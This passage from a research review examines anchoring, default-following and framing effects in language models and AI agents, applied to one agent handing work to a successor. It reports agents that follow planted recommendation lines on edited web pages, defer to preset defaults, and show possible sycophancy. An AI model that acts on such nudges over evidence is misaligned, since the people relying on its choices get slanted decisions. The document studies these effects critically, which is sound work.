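| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The slot machine had little effect on the larger models' answers, but the comparison question still shifted them on about a third of the items. Perhaps these models had learned to distinguish an irrelevant number from a hint, but the gap is only suggestive because the two columns use different criteria. Huang and colleagues required a statistically significant difference in both cases, plus an index above 0.4 for the comparison question and an average change of more than 20% for the slot machine. Neither criterion checks the direction of the change (they took the absolute value of the index), so an answer that moved away from the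 anchor would also count as anchored.

An anchor can also shift the probabilities of a model's answers without changing its top answer, so sampled answers may miss a small effect. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore measured the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and compared the expected values after anchors of 10 and 65. The six open models were small and old even in 2025: Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. The expected value was mostly higher after the higher anchor, but the size of the difference varied a lot between models. In the prompts, a roulette wheel landed on the anchor, which was then used in a comparison question, so the study mixes the two kinds of test.

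Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. That contribution did not always change in the same direction as the estimate. A model's estimate can rise after a high anchor even when that anchor raised the probabilities no more than the low anchor did.

The most recent test puts the same numbers under both descriptions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions with anchors at one and a half times the true value and at two-thirds of it. In one condition the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Jhang computed the index on logarithms, so that doubling an estimate counts equally whether the quantity is large or small. (The payment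 example would come out at 0.42 instead of 0.4.)

With the random number, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025 running without its thinking mode, had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did. The models responded differently to the change of source. This is hard to interpret because both "reliable" numbers were wrong by design, and ignoring them was sensible for a model that could already answer correctly.

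### What the model already knows

Current models may look so resistant to anchors mainly because they already know the answers. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for these two models and reported only descriptive figures.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the two situations separately on one model, gpt-oss-120b. On general-knowledge quantities, the median index was exactly zero. On matched questions about invented commodities, which the model can't have read about, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, about twice the human baseline of 0.49. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study made no real difference. Bose points out that a rational reader with no other information could also rely almost entirely on the anchor. In the formula above, $s$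 is very large for an invented commodity, so almost any number with some connection to the question should get nearly all the weight.

A model's confidence seems to affect its resistance to an anchor more than its knowledge does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises an earlier behavioural study by Owusu and Feldman from the same year, in which confidently wrong models could resist an anchor, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Arithmetic explains some of this. Adding 2 nats to a rival answer's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 88% if the model was undecided, but only from 1% to 7% if the model was nearly sure of another answer. A prior weight below 1 would weaken the protection that confidence gives without removing it.

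Estimating the time left on a half-finished rewrite is much more like answering a question about an invented commodity than one about Norway, because the successor can count the remaining files but has no memory of how long such work takes in this codebase. So the small anchoring indices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions are weak evidence that those models would resist a predecessor's estimate of "about three days". If the successor has little else to go on, it may be right to rely on that estimate. Relying on it does harm when the predecessor was no better informed and the successor can't tell.

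### One question tested 2,430 ways

All these experiments chose particular prompts, and the choice can determine the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated this by running the same basic anchoring test in every combination of the following choices:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
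- three distances between the anchor and the plausible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor (in a comparison question, embedded in the text, or incidentally)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which were either kept or removed

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. The outlier rule affects only the analysis, so there are 1,215 experimental conditions, each analysed in two ways. The index ranged from below zero, where the anchor had the reverse effect, to above 1.0. The typical human range is 0.3 to 0.6.

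Depending on which three models, prompt and question a researcher picked from this set, they could report consistent, human-like anchoring across model families or none at all. Either selection would look like a reasonable experiment, and testing several models would add little assurance if the researcher chose them after seeing the results. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis before they collect data. Jhang did this for the main comparisons.

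The spread does not show that anchoring in language models isn't real. Vaccaro says the demonstration is illustrative and takes no position on that question. Some of the spread is expected if anchoring depends on what a model knows, since the index should be near zero for a question with a familiar answer but not for an obscure one. The spread does rule out a general claim such as "this model has an anchoring index of 0.5" on the basis of one prompt, because an index describes a model together with a question, an anchor and a way of presenting it.

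The top of the range matters most when a predecessor tries to sway its successor, because it can try another wording as easily as a researcher can.

### Where the anchor acts in the network

Two studies have looked inside small open models to find where anchoring arises. Huang and colleagues used ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had shown anchoring. Like Kawada and Kellis, they copied internal states from one run into another, here to test how far this restored the original answer after the prompt was disrupted. Restoring the states at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" made a difference only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. Even there, those words did not clearly matter more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues call the effect shallow and locate it in the stage where the model combines words into larger units of meaning.

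In a more controlled task, Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, and the control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (both from 2024), each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

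All four models' answers moved towards the anchor. A rough anchoring index, calculated from the reported shifts with expected values instead of medians, is about 0.34 for the tuned Qwen model, 0.25 for its base version, and 0.09 and 0.08 for the two Llama models. The anchor is always one of the nine options, so part of the shift could come from a tendency to pick a number that has just appeared in the text.

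To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues measured how much the anchor narrowed the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct option and the anchor option. They then treated the network as a graph of components joined by connections, and ranked the connections by how much each seemed to contribute to the narrowing. As a check, they ran the control prompt and overwrote everything except the top-ranked connections with values from the anchored run. If those connections account for the effect, this should restore the original gap.

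It largely did. On a scale where 1 means full recovery from even the smallest set of connections, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 when ranking connections, and between 0.60 and 0.71 when ranking whole components. Owusu and colleagues conclude that pathways between components explain anchoring better than isolated "biased" components do. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because connections are a finer unit than components and tend to score better on other tasks too.

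They also found that low and high anchors used largely the same pathways within a model, so the network doesn't appear to have separate mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates. Llama's pathways were concentrated in the earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, but Qwen's were in the middle and later layers, so "shallow" doesn't describe both model families. Instruction tuning left the pathways at about the same depth but changed which connections mattered most. An engineer who had weakened the relevant connections in a base model would therefore have to search again after tuning.

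### Reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard the number. Lou and Sun tried this on the three GPT models. They also tried asking the models to reason step by step, to state the relevant principles first, and to reflect on their answers. They judged all four remedies insufficient. They recommend supplying hints from several sides, so that no single number dominates. For the payment note, that would mean giving both an optimistic and a pessimistic figure.

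Training a model to reason seems to reduce anchoring more than prompting it to reason. The two reasoning models in the eleven-model comparison, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were anchored least often overall, on 22% and 25% of questions. But GPT-4o came next at 27%, and these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also mentioned the anchor less often in its written reasoning on questions where it wasn't anchored. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that other considerations dilute the anchor's effect, but the model could equally be ignoring the anchor on questions it finds easy.

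Their tests of remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were discouraging. Asking the model to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen. Giving Qwen a second turn to improve its answer raised its share to 48.0%. Having the model set out its own standard for judging the question before answering worked best, cutting Llama's share to 24.7%. In Qwen, this reduced the effect of comparison questions but increased the effect of irrelevant numbers, so the total stayed about the same.

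An agent could apply the same idea by estimating the remaining work from the repository before it opens its predecessor's note. No experiment here tested that order, and in the remedy above the model had already seen the anchor. The agent would at least have its own estimate to compare with its predecessor's.

Asking for several estimates at once does not reliably reduce anchoring. When Jhang had models give five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

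Prompts meant to reduce bias can also lower accuracy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a set of judgment biases that pools anchoring with three others, including the sunk-cost fallacy. Such prompts lowered accuracy on this set by 4.4%. Adjusting the models' internal states directly worked better, cutting biased responses by 26 to 32% across four families of bias. But for the judgment biases, it lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

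In a handoff, the successor should usually give the anchor some weight, and it needs a way to judge how much. The note could help by giving the basis for its figure, for instance that the first two files took a day and five similar ones remain. A record of how earlier estimates compared with the time actually taken would help more. If work that this predecessor estimated at three days has usually taken six, the successor should correct the estimate to six days before giving it any weight, and buying the queue then looks like the better plan.

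## Defaults and recommended options

The payment note's default is to continue the queue rewrite. A successor that follows it may be reasonably trusting that its predecessor knew the code, or it may be taking whatever option the text puts first. A single run looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a task where the experimenter knows how good the default is but the agent has to spend resources to find out.

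### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, adapted a game of this kind from research on people. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each prize. Each prize is worth a stated number of points, but the cells, which show how many of that prize each basket holds, start out hidden. The player can reveal cells, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The player earns the value of everything in that basket minus the points spent on reveals. Language models play a text version by calling functions that reveal a cell or select a basket.

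In half of the default trials, the game offers the player one basket at the start. The player can accept it or play on as usual, and can still choose that basket later. This default is always the basket with the most prizes in total, whatever those prizes are worth. In the other half, the game makes no offer, but the experimenters use the same rule to identify a basket and measure how often players choose it.

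People chose an option in 51% of trials when it was not offered as the default and in 88% when it was. Without the default offer, most of the fourteen models, released between 2023 and 2025, also chose it in about 51% of trials. With the offer, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose it in 100% of trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini in 99%. Five stronger reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5) did not differ significantly from people.

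### When accepting is a good policy

Accepting every default without looking earned more points in this game than searching did, so a 100% acceptance rate is not necessarily a sign of blind obedience. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier preprint on eight of these models, reported that the four models that always took the default each earned about 179.5 points per trial. Without a default, people earned 161 and the best model, GPT-5, earned 167. People who were offered the default earned 175.

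The default is good on average because a basket with more prizes is usually worth more. It fails when one type of prize is worth far more than the others. For example, if one basket has 3 A prizes and 9 B prizes and another has 7 A prizes and 2 B prizes, the first is the default because it has more prizes, but the second is worth more if A prizes are far more valuable than B prizes.

| Value of the prizes | Default (3 A, 9 B) | Other basket (7 A, 2 B) |
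|---|---|---|
| A = 15, B = 15 | 180 | 135 |
| A = 26, B = 4 | 114 | 190 |

In the second row, accepting the default loses 76 points. Revealing the two A cells would have cost 4.

Trials with a worse default test judgment best, because a careful player and an obedient one act the same when the default is good. In the preprint, both people and models accepted bad defaults at the start about as often as good ones. This alone doesn't show poor judgment, because players had to accept or decline before seeing any cell. But they could see the prize values from the beginning, so a sharper test would be whether they accept the default less often as those values become more unequal.

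Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at the start, unless its prompt included examples of human play. Yet across all the prompts, it ended up with the default basket in roughly 90% of trials, far more often than players chose the same basket when it wasn't offered as a default.

### Suggestions picked at random

In suggestion trials, the game recommends a basket at random, so the usual quality of recommended options doesn't justify following it. The recommendation is a line such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!", and the game reveals that one cell for free. The free cell is the one with the most prizes in the basket, so it is weak evidence about the other cells.

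A player choosing at random among six baskets would take the suggested one 17% of the time. In the preprint, when the suggestion came before they had chosen anything, people took it in 37% of trials (35% in the 2026 paper) and the eight models took it in 62 to 99%. This time, compliance lowered earnings. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion, the same as people, but no more than 159 with an early one, while people's earnings hardly changed.

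When the suggestion arrived after the player had provisionally picked a basket, people switched to the suggested basket in 25% of trials. Some drop from the rate for early suggestions is reasonable, because the player already has a basket it knows to be decent. Many models still switched in 42 to 77% of trials, and the preprint shows them leaving a better basket for a worse one. But o3 Mini, which followed early suggestions too readily and far more often than people did, took late ones only 7% of the time. A randomly chosen basket is the best of six about one time in six, so 7% is probably too low.

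The game's design can also influence where a player looks first. In another version, revealing a cell deducts 1 point in one randomly chosen row and 3 points in the others. People made their first reveal in the 1-point row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize and 57% of the time when it didn't. When it didn't, eight of the fourteen models started there in 83 to 100% of trials. Starting there is partly sensible, since it uses fewer points. Similarly, a handoff note that supplies a ready-made command for one test makes that test the easiest to run, so the agent will probably run it first.

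### More reasoning, at a price

Cherep and colleagues also varied how much three of the reasoning models could think before each step. GPT-5 took the default in 99% of trials at minimal reasoning effort, and less often at higher settings. At medium effort, all three models took it less often than people did. The pattern was similar for early suggestions, 64% of which GPT-5 accepted at minimal effort and 60% at low effort. Prompting models to think step by step, or showing them examples of human play, had little effect.

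In the default trials, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, perhaps because it used extra reasoning to evaluate the offer.

The paper compares models with human behaviour rather than with good decisions. Ignoring random suggestions is plainly an improvement, but declining a default worth 179.5 points to search for something better may not be. A model that accepts such a default less often than people do therefore isn't necessarily more rational.

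### Net pull

Acceptance rates mix the effect of a default with how attractive the option was already. *Net pull* separates them. It is the probability that a model gives an option when it is the default, minus the probability it gives the same option without a default:

$$\text{net pull}(d) = P(d \mid d \text{ is the default}) - P(d \mid \text{no default}).$$

In the basket game, people accepted the default basket in 88% of trials and chose the same basket in 51% of trials without the offer, a net pull of 37 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted it in 99% of trials and chose it in 34% without the offer, a net pull of 65 points. The default shifted the model's choices nearly twice as much as people's, although their acceptance rates differed by only 11 points.

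The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the default made the model less likely to choose the option. If a model already gives an option a probability of 0.9, a default can add at most 0.1, so a small net pull may mean either that the default had little influence or that the model was already likely to choose the option.

In an invented example using the payment note, 30 of 100 successors continue the rewrite after reading the neutral record. When the only change is that the record makes the rewrite the default, 75 of 100 continue it. The net pull is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Unlike lock-in, net pull is measured before any contrary evidence appears.

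### One default in four wordings

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured net pull in two games about shared resources. In the extraction game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. In the contribution game, each player puts between 0 and 30 units into a public account. If the total reaches 60, all players keep their savings. Otherwise, they all lose 90% of them.

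They tested seven models: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. The method needs the probability of each possible answer, so it can't be used on models that don't expose these probabilities, including Claude and Gemini. Each model made a single choice, with reasoning switched off and no feedback from earlier rounds.

Every prompt with a default contained a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences. The table shows the mean net pull for each sentence across all the default values tested.

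| Sentence after the pre-filled value | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

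The permissive sentence, which invites the model to choose whatever it prefers, had the weakest effect in both games. Presenting the number as a suggestion from "the system" produced more net pull than presenting it as a plain default in the extraction game but less in the contribution game, so a suggestion is not reliably stronger.

Changes in wording moved individual models much further than the averages. When 26 was the default, GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 0.27 after the "pre-selected" sentence and 0.88 after the "pre-filled" one. Both raw probabilities have the same no-default baseline, so the net pull also rose by 0.61. When 18 was the default, Llama 3.3 gave it a probability of 0.99 after the "pre-selected" sentence and 0.00 after the permissive one.

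Other results don't fit the pattern. GPT-5.1 kept 26 with a probability of at least 0.92 under every wording, while Llama 3.3 almost never kept it. For GPT-5.4, the probability of 26 was higher with the permissive sentence (0.50) than with the "pre-selected" one (0.27).

Taking 26 tokens is greedy but can be rational, although Montero-Porras and colleagues made it the default because they considered it indefensible, so that only the default could explain choosing it. A player who takes $x$ tokens while the other three take $O$ in total earns $x\,(2.3 - 0.025\,(O + x))$, which is highest at $x = 46 - O/2$. A selfish player should therefore take 26 if it expects the others to take 40 between them. That is about 13 each, close to the average of 14.4 taken by players without a default in the human version of the game. GPT-5.4's jump still needs explaining, because the rewording gave it no new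 information about the other players.

The effect of a default varies more between models than between wordings in the figures reported by Montero-Porras and colleagues, although they conclude the opposite. Averaged over the four wordings, the models range from 0.32 to 0.77 in the extraction game and from 0 to 0.63 in the contribution game. In both games, this range is wider than the range between wordings. Gemma 4's choices did not shift at all in the contribution game under any wording. The data do support the narrower claim that a test with one prompt can't establish how susceptible a model is.

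Two further results matter for handoffs. Net pull was weaker when the model had only three options (0, 15 or 30) instead of thirty-one, and a successor usually has only a few possible next steps. Making an option the default also raised its probability more when it wasn't already the model's favourite option (0.59 against 0.25 in the extraction game), though the ceiling on net pull accounts for some of that gap.

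These models were also not consistently easier to sway than people. With a default of 11, people's average choice moved 44% of the way from their usual choice to the default. The models' average choice moved 110%, slightly past the default. With a default of 23, the figures were 63% for people and 59% for the models.

### Agents that shop

The games are artificial, so Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a program that edits web pages before an agent reads them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, they used it in over 80,000 runs with agents built on 17 models. Each agent had to compare two products in an online shop and put the better one in its basket. In some runs, a line under one product's name recommended it, for instance as a best seller or as the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. Other lines contained a discount offer, a claim that supplies were limited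 or a mention of a drawback.

The table gives the average effect of these lines for some of the models, in percentage points. The products differ in rating and price in the first column, while in the second the experimenters made their ratings and prices equal.

| Chooser | Ratings and prices differ | Ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
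| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested |

For GPT-5 and o3, the added line served mainly as a tie-breaker. It changed few choices when the agent could compare ratings and prices and about half when it couldn't, which is close to how a reasonable shopper would use a weak recommendation. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the line only because it nearly always chose the first product it saw.

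Cherep and colleagues report that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but for the added lines this depends on the comparison. The 30 human participants saw only products that differed in rating and price, and in that condition the lines swayed nine of the 17 models less than they swayed people. The much larger effects in the second column come from a condition in which no people were tested.

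In the online grocery experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, 3,600 agents each chose between two products in six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. Each product was preselected for half of the agents, so the preselected product would be chosen 50% of the time if defaults had no effect. Agents kept it in about 92% of choices with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning set to high, which is 42 and 36 percentage points above that baseline. The effect varied widely between models. High reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate from 84% to 48%, which leaves no net pull toward the default, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 100% in at least one default condition.

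Another group of agents saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. They chose that product in about 96% of cases without reasoning and 98% with it. Reasoning thus weakened the effect of a bare preselection but slightly strengthened the effect of a recommendation that came with a reason. Halimeh and colleagues interpret this as deliberation redirecting the influence without making agents more robust. But higher customer satisfaction is a good reason to pick one of two cartons of milk if a shopper knows nothing else about them. The experiment didn't include false or irrelevant labels, so it can't show whether reasoning agents would have disregarded them.

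### Why a default pulls

One explanation is that a model treats a default as an implied recommendation, since whoever set it presumably had a reason. This fits the shopping results, where the added line had the most influence when the agent had little other information. It fits the resource games less well. The "pre-filled" sentence mentions nobody who might have recommended the number, yet it had as strong an effect in the extraction game as "the system suggests".

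The standard explanation for why people keep defaults is that it saves effort. This may also apply to agents that operate a browser, since keeping a preselected product takes one fewer step. In the basket game, accepting the default also avoids paying for reveals. But saved effort can't explain the net pull of 0.70 in the resource games, where the model had to write one number whether or not it kept the default.

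The models may also be treating the default as an instruction. Training rewards them for following instructions, and "Your extraction this round: 26" reads much like an order, or like an answer already filled in. All four sentences let the model pick another number, but the "pre-filled" one presents keeping the value as one of two possible actions, while the permissive one contains only an instruction to select. In the preprint, Cherep and colleagues speculate about a related cause, sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

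The strongest evidence for instruction-following comes from a side experiment in ABxLab, in which the prompt described the user. When the user was described as distrusting expert recommendations, the effect of the added lines nearly vanished. When the user was described as valuing them highly, the agents followed the lines almost without exception and largely stopped responding to price and rating. So the agents could disregard a recommendation when the prompt gave them a reason to, but they treated the user's preference as all-or-nothing instead of weighing it against other considerations.

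Finally, the number might act as an anchor, or the model might repeat a figure that has just appeared in its context. The resource games had no condition that mentioned 26 without making it the default, so their results can't rule this out. But it can't explain the whole effect, because the "pre-filled" and permissive prompts both include the number twice and still differ by 0.28 in both games. An experimenter could separate anchoring from an implied recommendation by telling some models that a random-number generator had picked the default, which should remove the recommendation but keep the anchor.

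### "Continuing the queue rewrite"

The payment note resembles the line "Your extraction this round: 26" more than it resembles any of the sentences that followed that line. It states the next action as settled and doesn't mention that the successor may choose another. All four tested wordings did mention this, so the note could have a stronger influence than any of them. But a successor in 2026 normally reasons before it acts, chooses among a handful of options and has a repository to look at, all of which should weaken that influence. A half-finished rewrite also differs from a pre-filled number because work has already gone into it, and following a plan takes many steps instead of one.

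The predecessor could at least word the default differently:

> Next step pre-set to the queue rewrite. Keep it or choose another.

> A queue rewrite is in progress. Choose whichever next step you think best.

Judging by the extraction game, the second version should influence the successor less on average, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 were exceptions, so the operator would have to test it on the model in question. The operator could also tell the successor in its instructions that the previous agent's next step is only a proposal. The ABxLab result suggests that this could work, but also that it might make the successor reject good plans along with bad ones.

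Permissive wording has the same drawback. In the extraction game, it weakened the pull towards both 26 tokens and 11, the best choice for the group. Any note will also influence its reader to some extent, because some option has to come first. In an interview for *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep said that attacks on agents can potentially be detected and removed, but nudges will always exist.

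Telling the successor how long a check would take helps more, much as the basket game states its price per cell. Suppose the rewrite needs three more eight-hour days, all of them wasted if the diagnosis is wrong, and a one-hour test with a single worker would reliably expose the mistake. The test is worth running whenever the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 1 in 24, or about 4%. The predecessor in the earlier example was wrong 31% of the time, so its successor should run the test first, however the note words the default.

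## The same options in different words

Telling a model that its predecessor is wrong 31% of the time gives it the same information as telling it that the predecessor is right 69% of the time. The wording should therefore not affect whether the model checks its predecessor's diagnosis, but two experiments from late 2026 suggest that it would affect many models' decisions.

### Equivalent wording, emphasis and omission

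A writer can slant a note without stating anything false. It can restate facts in equivalent words, stress some facts over others, or leave facts out. Take this neutral record of the payment test:

> The payment test fails in 4 of 20 runs. One log shows two workers taking the same payment. Nobody has run the test with a single worker. The rewrite covers two of seven files.

| Change | Rewritten note |
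|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | The payment test passes in 16 of 20 runs. One log shows two workers taking the same payment. Nobody has run the test with a single worker. The rewrite has five of seven files still to cover. |
| Emphasis | Key finding: two workers took the same payment. The payment test fails in 4 of 20 runs, and the rewrite covers two of seven files. (The finding comes from one log, and nobody has run the test with a single worker.) |
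| Omission | The payment test fails in 4 of 20 runs. A log shows two workers taking the same payment. The rewrite covers two of seven files. |

Only equivalent wording can produce a framing effect in the strict sense, because a reader can work out either text from the other. The emphasis version keeps every fact, but "key finding" adds a judgement, which may be good or bad, about which fact matters. The omission version lacks evidence, so the remedy is to give the successor the missing fact.

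Communication researchers often use "framing" more broadly. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) draws on a theory that also counts selecting and emphasising facts as framing. Mixing these senses makes an experiment's results hard to interpret, because a change of choice is plainly irrational only if the two texts are equivalent.

### Safe options and gambles

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested how equivalent wordings affect choices between a safe option and a gamble. One of their four scenarios, an outbreak that threatens 600 people, closely follows Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The other three put a reserve fund, municipal equipment and a forest at risk. Each scenario had a mirrored version that described the same facts as losses instead of gains, or the reverse.

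The 11,519 choices came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without reasoning first. When they saw only the scenario, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap was 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, so several models were more sensitive to the wording than the people in that experiment.

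In other runs, the model could first read more about the options. It saw the names of seven information cards (cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected) and could select up to two, three or four to read before choosing an option. The table shows the gap between gain and loss wording in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
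| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Seventeen of the 18 gaps with cards were smaller than the same model's gap without them. But only two were reliably within 10 points, the limit Chandramouli and Gernand had set in advance for a gap small enough to ignore. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew as it read more.

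The improvement may also have little to do with resisting the wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models nearly always opened the worst-case card. Models that had leaned towards the gamble under loss wording therefore read mostly reasons to drop it. Under gain wording they were already choosing the safe option almost every time, so the gap had to shrink. (The prompt also changed, from one turn to two, which may account for part of the drop from no cards to two.)

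Log-odds help separate the two explanations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, loss wording lowered the log-odds of a safe choice by an estimated 2.1 nats both with no cards and with four. As with anchors, a given shift in log-odds changes fewer choices when the model is already almost certain to choose one option. So the cards may have made Gemini more likely to choose the safe option without weakening the wording's effect on its log-odds. Some effect of the wording remained detectable on this scale in every model except Qwen3 at two cards.

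For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs containing that sentence and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs on every other scenario. They may have recognised the sentence from the disease problem, the standard example of a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand also point out that the two versions of the outbreak may not be quite equivalent, because one specifies that 400 people die and the other specifies only that 200 are saved.

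### The comparison with students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State. When the students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference. The design can't show whether reading more protects people from framing.

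The students never saw the mirrored versions, so the outbreak and the fund were always gains and the storm and the wildfire were always losses. The gain scenarios also always came first. The 19-point difference (calculated before rounding) could therefore come from the topics, the order or the wording. Students also chose how many cards to open. They opened none or one in 28% of the gain decisions but 54% of the later loss decisions, perhaps because they were getting tired. Those who kept reading may have been more careful to begin with. The models, by contrast, were given a limit and picked all their cards before reading any.

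### The same probability in requests for advice

A successor rarely chooses between a sure thing and a lottery. More often, it decides whether to go ahead with one plan. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. In one prompt, someone is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model has to answer yes, no or uncertain.

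Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 such scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and presented each at four different probabilities. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They grouped each model's answers to the neutral, gain and loss versions of a scenario at one probability. In 32.4% of the 6,644 groups with three valid answers, the model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often (63%) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (22%).

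Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6% of groups. In 98.1% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Loss wording turned an "uncertain" into a "no" in 1,301 groups and a "yes" into an "uncertain" in another 681, so about 92% of all changes were a single step away from recommending the action. With only three possible answers, a slight change of leaning can tip a borderline case. The models' risk ratings rose by just 0.29 on a five-point scale, which also suggests that the underlying shift was modest. (Some of it might even be reasonable, since a person who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting at reluctance.)

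Switching between gain and loss wording changed the models' recommendations much more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Zhang and colleagues put conversational versions of 32 scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running each prompt three times. Recommendations differed 34.3% of the time between a run with gain wording and a run with loss wording, compared with 7.1% between two runs of the same prompt.

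Loss wording made models more willing to gamble in the card experiment and less willing to act in this one. The results are compatible because the wording applied to different things. Chandramouli and Gernand described both options as losses, which makes the sure loss look bad and the gamble look like a chance to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues described only the proposed action by its chance of failing and said nothing about the alternative. In the payment note, "the rewrite may not fix the failures" would probably discourage the rewrite. A note that listed what the shop stands to lose under every option might encourage the successor to risk three days on the rewrite.

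### Reasoning models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models chose between gambles. Framing the choices as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a large effect on conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Comparisons between pairs of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. The 360 people who faced the same gambles were also less swayed by framing than the conversational models.

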